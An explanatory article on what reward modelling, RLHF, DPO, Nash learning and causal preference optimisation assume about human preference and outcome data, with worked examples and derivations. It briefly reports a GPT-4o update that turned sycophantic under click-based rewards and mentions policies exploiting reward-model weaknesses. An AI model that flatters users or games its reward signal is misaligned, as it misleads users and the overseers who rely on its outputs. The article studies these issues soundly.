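# Learning from human preference and outcome data: what reward modelling, RLHF and direct preference optimisation assume

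## What do these methods learn from, and what do they estimate?

Learning from human feedback is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust a model according to people's judgments of text. In pre-training, which comes earlier, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. It can then continue a document but has no particular tendency to answer questions well or to decline dangerous requests. Developers also write good answers for the model to imitate, but many of the qualities they want, such as tact or creativity, are hard to capture in a single correct answer, and people usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

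The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first fits a reward model, which gives each response a score meant to predict people's choices, and then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on people's comparisons. A smaller group of methods borrows from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of deliberate changes. All these methods use a limited set of human judgments to train a model that will write new responses, mostly for people who supplied none of those judgments. Whether that works depends on how people choose, who judged what, and which responses they saw.

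### Two kinds of record

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, uses one such record as a running example. In the prompt (the text given to the model), a person asked whether it knew who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the reader should check recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's response, which was the correct one and was also longer and more cautious. The record contains only the prompt, the two responses and the person's choice, so it doesn't show which of these qualities mattered.

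Much preference data comes from paid raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA assembled 40,476 comparisons. The prompts came from collections of real chatbot conversations, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one. Three to five raters then independently compared the answers on a six-grade scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, or marked neither as valid. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions took part. Raters who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed software engineering experience.

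The team then dropped every sample that any rater had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining sample, it kept the three judgments that agreed most, and discarded the sample if those three were more than two points apart. Agreement in the published data is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but Wang and colleagues attribute part of that to the filtering.

Less heavily filtered judgments can be less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people redid their own side-by-side comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on strong ones.

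Each record in outcome data consists of one text and one person's rating of it or reaction to it. One example comes from a survey experiment by the political scientists Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer, which Nakamura and Imai (2026) reanalyse in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*. Fong and Grimmer built short arguments about the 2019 Hong Kong protests from interchangeable passages, with over 500,000 possible combinations. They randomly assigned one argument to each of 1,983 respondents in December 2019 and 2,072 in October 2020. One text opens with "Many protesters carry American flags to demonstrate their love of liberty" and goes on to describe police brutality. After reading, each respondent rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the United States should support the protesters. If someone read that text and answered 70, their record would be the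 text and the number 70.

This respondent did not rate the writing. The number measures an opinion held after reading, so a model trained to raise it learns to persuade, which may not be the same as writing well. Other outcome data are closer to ratings of the text itself. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) mention Amazon ratings and Reddit upvotes, and also use a dataset in which paid raters marked comments as hate speech or not. At the time, they counted thousands of outcome datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, and fewer than 50 datasets of pairs.

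Researchers can turn ratings into comparisons, but they can't recover the ratings from the comparisons alone. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 paid participants write their own prompts and rate up to four responses by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored each position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. The South African example comes from this dataset, so its winner and loser began as two slider positions. A record of which response won doesn't show whether the participant thought both were excellent or both were poor. Ratings also have weaknesses. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider demands more thought, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected both ratings and comparisons from paid raters, including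 25 ratings for each of 15 responses to 50 open-ended prompts, and found that the spread of ratings varied a great deal from one example to the next.

Users of a product also supply both kinds of data. The training set in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines NVIDIA's paid comparisons with votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, and suspects that the clicks contributed.

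Some companies collect feedback without asking users to click anything. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor converts users' reactions to its coding model into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours. The company tracks, among other things, whether the model's edits remain in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Such data are plentiful and cheap to collect, but unlike the Hong Kong survey, this method does not randomly assign what each person reads.

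### The policy and the order of training

Researchers call the model being trained a policy. For any prompt x, the policy assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. If asked about the South African president, it might give some probability to the bare name "Jacob Zuma", more to a sentence about Ramaphosa, and a little to each of many other replies. Preference training moves probability from some responses to others. The reference policy is the model before preference training. RLHF and DPO both penalise the trained policy for departing from the reference policy. They do so because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without improving.

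Developers usually start with a pre-trained model and apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses written by people or by other models. The fine-tuned model typically serves as the reference policy. Developers then apply preference training and test the result. OpenAI gives a promising candidate to a small share of users and compares their clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use with those of other users before releasing it to everyone. Developers can then use feedback from the released model in the next round.

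Recent training recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, but at different points in training. The open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were trained with DPO before that stage, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), whereas *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports using RLHF after it.

The judgments need not be human, either. Olmo 3's DPO stage includes 125,000 pairs that rely on GPT-4.1 as a judge and another 125,000 that rely on a rule of thumb for pairing better responses with worse ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents this stage as a way to make the model more capable, whereas earlier work presented it mainly as a way to match human preferences. The same arithmetic applies to either kind of pair, but a policy fitted to machine-made pairs reflects people's preferences only as far as the judge or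 rule that produced them does.

### Inferring the taste of a town

The statistical terms are easier to learn from an example that doesn't involve language models. Suppose a restaurant serving very spicy food opens in a town of 10,000 people, and the owner wants to know the average score out of ten that all the residents would give it after eating there. That average is the estimand, the quantity to be estimated. An estimator is a procedure for calculating a guess at the estimand from data. The obvious one is to average the scores on the cards that diners fill in.

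Say 2,000 residents love hot food and would give the place a 9, while the other 8,000 would give it a 4. The town's average is 5. But people who love hot food are more likely to come and make up four-fifths of the diners, so the cards average 8.

More cards will make the average settle more firmly on 8, but even an unlimited number would not determine the town's verdict. The verdict is not identifiable from the cards alone, because the same cards could come from a town where everyone who stayed at home would have given an 8 or from one where they would all have given a 2. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an automated judge that favours long responses. Without unbiased human judgments to compare with the judge's scores, collecting more scores only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

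Causal inference describes the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each resident's potential outcome is the score they would give if they ate at the restaurant, whether or not they ever do. The estimand is the average over the whole town, but the owner sees scores only from the people who came. Love of hot food is a confounder because it affects both who eats there and how they score the meal.

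The owner could instead pick guests by lottery. If everyone picked accepts, the guests will resemble the town, apart from chance, and their cards will average about 5. Or the owner could ask each diner whether they love hot food and then weight the two groups by their shares of the town, which gives 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The weighting is right only if the diners in each group score the food as the absent members of that group would. It also needs coverage, meaning that some people who dislike hot food must have eaten there, because no weight can make up for a group with no cards.

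Misspecification is a separate problem, and selecting people at random does not fix it. Suppose a restaurant owner picks guests at random, varies the amount of chilli from table to table, and fits the best straight line to their scores. If people like medium heat best, the true scores rise and then fall as chilli increases. The data are good enough to reveal this pattern, but no straight line can match it, so the fit stays wrong however many dinners the owner serves.

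For a language model, the text corresponds to the meal. Lin and colleagues give the example of people who use hate speech, who are more likely both to engage with hateful posts and to rate them well. Ratings from whoever happened to read such posts will therefore overstate how much the population at large would like them.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, extend the idea to comparisons. A rater receives a prompt and two responses, and has a potential choice for every pair they might have seen. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and prefer them that way. A reward model fitted to those choices could wrongly predict that jargon pleases everyone.

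PRISM can have this problem because its participants rated answers to prompts they wrote themselves. NVIDIA's raters judged answers to other people's prompts, so the problem can't arise in that way, although specialists still judged the answers to specialist questions. Coverage is also much harder to achieve for text than in the restaurant example. The town had one menu, but nearly every response that a trained policy writes will be new, so each method has to extrapolate from the responses people judged.

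### What each method aims at

Even with perfect data, the methods would not all optimise the same quantity. Suppose six out of ten people would rate response A at 7 out of 10 and the other four would rate it at 1, while all ten would rate response B at 6. B has the higher average, 6 against 4.6, but if everyone chooses the response they rate higher, A wins six of the ten comparisons. A method that maximises the average rating will therefore favour B, while one that maximises the share of comparisons won will favour A. A reward model fitted to the ten choices would also rank A first, because the choices don't show how much the four people disliked A.

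A policy's win rate is the share of comparisons its responses win against an opponent's. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that, without assumptions from outside the data, a form of win rate is the only measure of a policy that respects both people's choices and how often each response occurs. RLHF and DPO add such an assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their reward scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls RLHF and DPO two views of the same problem, and their targets are nearly identical. Causal preference optimisation, which Lin and colleagues developed for outcome data, targets an average over potential outcomes.

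| Method | Usual data | What it estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Preference data | A latent reward for each response, then the policy that earns the most reward after the penalty for leaving the reference policy | Bradley–Terry holds, and the reward model stays accurate on the responses that the new policy writes |
| DPO | Preference data | The policy that would be best for that reward under the same penalty, with no separate reward model | Bradley–Terry holds, and the model under training is flexible enough to represent that best policy |
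| Win-rate methods | Preference data | How often people would prefer the policy's responses to those of a given opponent | The data support good predictions of people's choices between the two policies' responses |
| Causal preference optimisation | Outcome data | The average outcome if randomly chosen people were shown the policy's texts | Chance decided who read which text, and the data cover the kinds of text that the policy writes |

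## What must hold of people's choices for a reward to be recovered?

RLHF and DPO both work backwards from people's choices to a reward that nobody ever reports. The Bradley–Terry model makes this possible by assuming a formula that connects the two. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the chance that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give A an even chance of being chosen, and that chance rises towards 1 as A's lead in reward grows. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the same formula in 1929 to rate chess players. Bradley's later survey, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable fields of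 application.

### Two derivations

One derivation assumes that when a rater compares two responses, their impression of each equals its reward plus random noise, and they pick the one with the stronger impression. Economists call this a random utility model. The derivation also assumes that the noise is independent across responses and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

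Write d for A's lead in reward, r_A − r_B. If the noise for A is t, the rater picks A whenever the noise for B is below t + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−(t+d))). Averaging over all values of t, with the substitution u = e^(−t), gives

P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−u(1 + e^(−d))) du = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d).

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what must hold to recover a reward from people's choices in RLHF. Every response must have one fixed reward for its prompt. Each rater adds a personal bias to that reward, and the biases must be independent draws with the same spread.

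Independence is a demanding condition. If two responses are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake, a rater's opinion of the content applies equally to both, so nearly everyone picks the correctly spelled one. Under Bradley–Terry, such near-unanimity implies a large gap in reward, even if the raters hardly care about the mistake.

The other derivation does not assume noise. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the axiom that the odds of picking A rather than B stay the same whatever other options are available. Let v(y) be the chance that a person picks y when every response is available. By the axiom, the odds of picking A rather than B when they are the only options are v(A) to v(B). So the chance of picking A is v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)), and writing v(y) as e^(r(y)) turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula.

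*A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that a full test of Luce's axiom would need choices from every possible set of options. Raters usually see only pairs. For pairs, Luce and Patrick Suppes gave a testable condition in 1965. For any three responses A, B and C, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews further derivations of the model, including a proof that it is the simplest model of paired comparisons under some plausible constraints. Its simplicity is a good reason to try it first, but doesn't show that people choose this way.

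### Fitting the model

To fit a reward model, researchers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For each record, let y_w be the response the person chose and y_l the other one. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood, a sum over all the records:

Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and response, and η is the list of weights. The difference in reward is η · [φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)], so estimating η is a logistic regression on differences in features. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* credits this version to A. Springall in 1973.

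Suppose the only features are the numbers of errors and sources. If the chosen response has one error and three sources, and the rejected one has two errors and one source, the regression uses only the differences, −1 error and +2 sources. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, has a difference of zero in every pair, so the data can't determine its weight.

For language models, the features come from inside the network. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features and the largest GPT-3 has 12,288, according to Liu and colleagues' statistical survey. Developers usually replace the output layer of a pre-trained model with one that produces a single number, then train the whole network on the comparisons, so the features change along with the weights.

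### What the choices can and cannot fix

If three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, people pick B over A, and A over C, with probability σ(1) = 0.73. They pick B over C with probability σ(2) = 0.88. These probabilities satisfy the condition on odds, because the odds are about 2.72 to 1 for B against A and for A against C, and 2.72 × 2.72 gives the odds for B against C, about 7.4 to 1.

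Choices can follow a consistent ranking and still violate this condition, in which case the model is misspecified. If people picked B over C 95% of the time and the other two probabilities stayed at 0.73, the ranking would still be B, A, C, but no set of rewards would reproduce all three probabilities.

Now add 10 to every reward, making them 11, 12 and 10. The differences are the same, and so are all three probabilities. This holds in general, and it is the only freedom left once the formula is fixed:

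- Suppose r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels from every difference between two responses to that prompt, so r and r′ predict the same choices and no amount of data can tell them apart.
- Conversely, suppose r and r′ give the same choice probabilities for every pair of responses to a prompt. Because σ always increases, equal probabilities mean equal differences. Pick any one response y₀ and let c(x) = r′(x, y₀) − r(x, y₀). Then r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x) for every other response y.

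Comparisons within a prompt therefore identify only the differences in reward between responses to that prompt. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another doesn't mean that the first response is better. The comparisons also don't establish a score above which a response is good enough. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to solve this problem by adding labels of good, normal or bad to the comparisons.

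The missing constant doesn't affect the trained policy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives a formula for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the results by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

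Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about how rewards are distributed, raters would make fewer mistakes, because two answers to different prompts tend to differ more in reward than two answers to the same prompt. They assume that a rater can compare a poem with an answer about tax as reliably as two answers about tax that differ by the same amount in reward, which seems doubtful.

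### Where the scale comes from

The width of the noise sets the unit of reward. If the Gumbel noise were twice as wide, rewards of 2, 4 and 0 would produce the same choices as rewards of 1, 2 and 0 do now. Researchers fix the width by convention, so that a difference of one unit of reward means odds of 2.7 to 1. The unit matters for the trained policy, since halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

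Bradley–Terry also assumes a particular distribution for the noise in people's choices. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a similar model with normally distributed noise. If B beats A and A beats C 73% of the time each, Thurstone's model predicts that B beats C 89% of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 88%. It would take thousands of comparisons to tell these apart. The predictions differ much more at the extremes. In a chain of six responses, each of which beats the next 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that the worst beats the best about once in 150 comparisons, and Thurstone's model predicts about once in 960. Training pushes a policy towards responses with extreme rewards, where the choice of noise distribution matters most and there are the fewest data.

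Both models infer how much people care from how consistently they choose. A single choice gives only the direction of a preference. Consistency can mislead because everyone may agree about something trivial, as with the spelling mistake. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses other signals to estimate the strength of a preference, including how quickly raters answer, which a later section discusses.

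### When nearly every response is unique

If each response has its own separate reward, the comparisons must also link the responses together. Suppose raters have compared A with B and C with D, but have not compared A or B with C or D. We can then learn how A compares with B and how C compares with D, but A's reward relative to C's could be anything. With unlimited data, and no choice completely certain, a chain of comparisons connecting every two responses is enough to recover their relative rewards.

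A finite dataset must meet a stricter condition, which goes back to work by Zermelo and by Lester Ford, who published on it in 1957. However one divides the responses into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Otherwise the best fit runs off to infinity. If B has won all its comparisons, for instance, raising its reward always makes the data more probable. (IPO, a variant of DPO in the next section, is partly an answer to this problem.)

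Chatbot rankings easily meet these conditions. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite an Arena dataset with 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average.

Reward modelling falls far short of this. Each response typically appears in only one pair, so N responses give N/2 isolated pairs, with one or a few choices for each.

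The pairs are linked by the assumption that reward depends on features that many responses share. Sun and colleagues compare this to sports analysts predicting a new team's strength from its players and funding. In the linear version, the data need feature differences that vary in every direction, instead of a chain of comparisons. If longer responses in the data always contain more sources, no regression can separate the effect of length from that of sources.

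Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's estimated reward differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes a fixed way of turning texts into features and a reward that changes smoothly with those features. So in practice, recovering a reward with Bradley–Terry also requires an assumption about which responses resemble each other. If the features leave out something people care about, more comparisons will not recover it.

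### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues also question whether reward modelling needs Bradley–Terry. If a developer generates 20 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any scoring function that ranks the responses correctly will pick the same one. For example, response B wins whether the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0 or 1, 10 and 0. The property needed here, which they call order consistency, is that the learned reward is higher for one response than for another exactly when the true reward is.

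Order consistency needs a weaker assumption about raters. They must pick the better response more than half the time, and more often as the gap in quality between the two responses grows, but that increase can follow a curve of any shape. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the ordering that agrees most often with such raters is the true one. Sun and colleagues therefore propose an alternative in which any standard classifier learns to predict, from each response on its own, whether it won or lost. The classifier's output is then used as the response's score.

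Their formal guarantee is less useful than this suggests, because it requires the learned ordering to agree with more than 85% of the raters' choices. Human choices may be too noisy for that. In the repeat experiment described earlier, people who were asked again after three days favoured the same response only 68% of the time. If each person's two choices were independent, even a model that always predicted the more likely choice could match at most 80% of their choices.

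Other uses, mainly the KL-penalised policy, need accurate differences between rewards as well as the right order. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 1, rewards of 1, 2 and 0 lead to a policy that produces B 67% of the time, A 24% and C 9%. With rewards of 1, 10 and 0, the order is the same but the policy produces B more than 99.9% of the time. An error in the differences therefore changes how far the policy moves from the reference and how much variety it keeps.

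Decisions under uncertainty also depend on the size of the differences between rewards, as Kaufmann and colleagues stress. For example, one policy might always write response A, while another writes B or C with equal probability. If the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0, both policies average 1. If the rewards are 1, 10 and 0, the second policy averages 5. The responses rank the same in both cases, so their order alone can't determine which policy is better. Reward differences are also needed to predict how often one policy's responses will beat another's.

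### Choices that no reward can explain

Unlike in the cases so far, people's combined choices may not be consistent with any ranking. Suppose A is a short answer, B a detailed one and C a friendly one. A third of people rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

If most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. No reward can reproduce this cycle, since r_A would have to exceed r_B, r_B exceed r_C, and r_C exceed r_A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, ties aside, a reward that ranks every majority choice higher exists whenever there is no such cycle. One can sort the responses by majority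 preference, number them from least to most preferred, and use the numbers as rewards. Having no cycles is a much weaker condition than Bradley–Terry, which also requires the reward to give the right choice probabilities.

A reward model fitted to a cycle still assigns rewards. If the three responses appear equally often in the data, it gives them equal rewards and predicts an even split for every pair. If C appears twice as often as A or B, it ranks B first, then C, then A. This happens because, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows, the best-fitting rewards reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, and B does well against C. A policy trained on those rewards would favour B over A, although two-thirds of people prefer A to B. If Bradley–Terry held, the mix of responses would not affect the rewards recovered from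 unlimited data, but when it fails, those rewards depend partly on how the developer collected the data.

Liu, Long and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. They also prove that if each rater in a fixed panel of three or more draws a ranking at random from what they call a Luce model, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But in a very large population that follows the same model, the share who prefer one response to another matches the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so a reward does exist. The cycles in the theorem come from the small size of the panel and don't show that the population's preferences are cyclic.

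The classic evidence that individuals can have cyclic preferences is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky offered students pairs of gambles from a series in which the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose slightly. Many chose the larger prize when the two gambles were neighbours in the series, because the chances looked almost the same, but chose the better chance when the gambles came from opposite ends. Tversky had selected participants who showed signs of this pattern in a trial session, so the experiment shows that such cycles can occur, but not how common they are.

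More recent evidence comes from the choices of language models, which now judge much of the preference data. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items, on four subjects: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and whom a runaway car should hit. They tested a consequence of every choice model that adds independent, identically distributed noise to a fixed score. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

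The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the question's wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several consistent rankings, like the three groups of people above. Human answers to the car dilemmas fitted a mixture equivalent to about 2.6 rankings. But mixing can't be the whole explanation, because a single ranking was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's answers on three of the four subjects, and that model broke the rule too.

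None of this directly measures cycles in people's choices between chatbot responses. Most preference datasets, including NVIDIA's, couldn't reveal a cycle, because finding one requires comparing every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning drops the reward. In its place, Munos and colleagues fit a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses together and estimates P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The model can represent any pattern of choices, including a cycle. Averaging over the responses that two policies write gives P(π ≻ π′), policy π's win rate against policy π′. The target is

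π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

One scores each candidate policy by its win rate against the opponent that does best against it, then chooses the policy with the highest score. No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because an opponent can always copy it and win half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem ensures that some policy guarantees one half. If both players use that policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy.

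In the cycle above, the solution is to write A, B and C a third of the time each. This mixture wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, whereas a policy that always wrote A would lose two-thirds of its comparisons to C. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the solution is a single response exactly when a majority prefers that response to each of the others, even if there is a cycle among the others.

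Nash learning also reacts more smoothly to changes in the population. If the three groups make up 36%, 32% and 32% of people, its policy writes A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores A slightly above B and C, so a policy that maximises that reward without a penalty would write A every time, although 64% of people prefer C to A.

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for both players and prove that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. They tested it on summarising Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge, and the best version beat an RLHF model in 60% of comparisons. They don't claim this proves their method is better, because the two methods used different learned models and they hadn't tuned either carefully.

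Replacing the reward with a general preference model has disadvantages. Under Bradley–Terry, how A compares with B and B with C determines how A compares with C. A general preference model can't assume this, so it has to learn more from the same comparisons and predict well for pairs of new responses. It also can't score a response on its own. Munos and colleagues argue that it depends less than a reward model on how the data were collected, but they acknowledge that this advantage is exact only with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

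Nash learning also discards the strength of preferences. Without a penalty, it would always write A in the earlier example, where A won six comparisons in ten but B had the higher average rating. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object that a good average can also hide failures on particular prompts or for particular groups. They keep the game but replace the average with measures that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

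A mixture of responses does not give each person their favourite either. In the symmetric cycle, a policy that always writes A gives a third of people their favourite, a third their second choice and a third their least favourite. A policy that picks at random produces the same proportions, but it gives everyone the same chance of getting their favourite, whereas always writing A gives the same people their least favourite every time.

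## How do RLHF and DPO turn the same comparisons into a policy?

RLHF and DPO aim for the same policy. For each prompt x, both try to maximise the average reward of the policy's responses, minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E_π means the average over responses y sampled from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how much extra reward offsets a given divergence from the reference.

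*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this objective to train GPT-2 to continue passages from books and summarise articles. The researchers wanted the penalty to keep the policy where the reward model was accurate, preserve variety, and protect qualities that raters weren't judging. In the book task, raters judged only whether a continuation was positive or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

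Without the penalty, the best policy would write the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

### The best policy under the penalty

To derive the formula for the best policy that the previous section described, put both terms into one average and divide by β:

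J(π) / β = E_π[log(π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / π(y | x))].

The quantities π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) do not usually sum to 1 over all responses. Call their sum Z(x), and divide by it to get a proper policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting π* into the average gives

J(π) / β = log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy.

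In the earlier example, the rewards are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Suppose the reference policy produces each equally often and β = 1. The exponentials of the rewards are 2.718, 7.389 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the new policy's probabilities are 0.245 for A, 0.665 for B and 0.090 for C. Its average reward is 1.58 and its penalty is 0.27, which leaves 1.31. Always producing B would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.10, which leaves 0.90, less than the 1.00 from keeping the reference policy unchanged.

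The result depends heavily on β. The best policy writes B 37% of the time at β = 10 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. A response with zero probability under the reference policy therefore keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

### RLHF: fit a reward, then practise

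RLHF first fits the reward model, using the log-likelihood from the previous section. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons. The team then shifted all the rewards by the same amount so that human-written answers averaged zero, which does not change the best policy.

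Calculating π* directly from a reward model is possible in principle but impractical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step, and the continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' book task were 24 tokens long, so each prompt had more than 10^112 possible continuations.

RLHF therefore approaches π* by trial and error. The policy writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. The training program then subtracts the penalty for that response:

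R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

J(π) is the average of R over the policy's own responses. A policy-gradient algorithm makes responses with an above-average R more likely and the others less likely. The updated policy then generates new responses. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each update can move the policy. Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO for two million responses. People don't have to judge any of these, so the method relies on the reward model to score responses that no rater has seen.

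Small differences in the penalty's code can change what the policy learns. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as in the formula for R, gives the correct gradient on average when the responses come from the current policy. Adding the log ratio to the loss and differentiating it gives a penalty that has no effect on average. This is because the average gradient of log π over the policy's own responses equals the gradient of their total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

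GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, puts a different estimate of the divergence in the loss. The gradient of this estimate is also biased, so GRPO does not optimise J(π). When Shah and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems, the version with the correct gradient gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. A program checked the answers, so these experiments test the penalty and not the learning of human preferences.

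### DPO: read the reward off the policy

DPO uses the formula for π* in reverse. RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the best policy, whereas *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts with a policy and asks which reward would make it the best. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is still impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and people compare responses to the same prompt. The difference in reward between the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l is therefore

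β log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)),

and Z(x) has cancelled. It is one of the prompt-only constants that comparisons can't determine.

In the example, the reference probability of each response is 1/3, so the implicit rewards are log(3 × 0.245) = −0.31 for A, 0.69 for B and −1.31 for C. B leads A by 1, and A leads C by 1, as in the original rewards. Adding log Z(x), which is 1.31, to each implicit reward gives back the original values of 1, 2 and 0.

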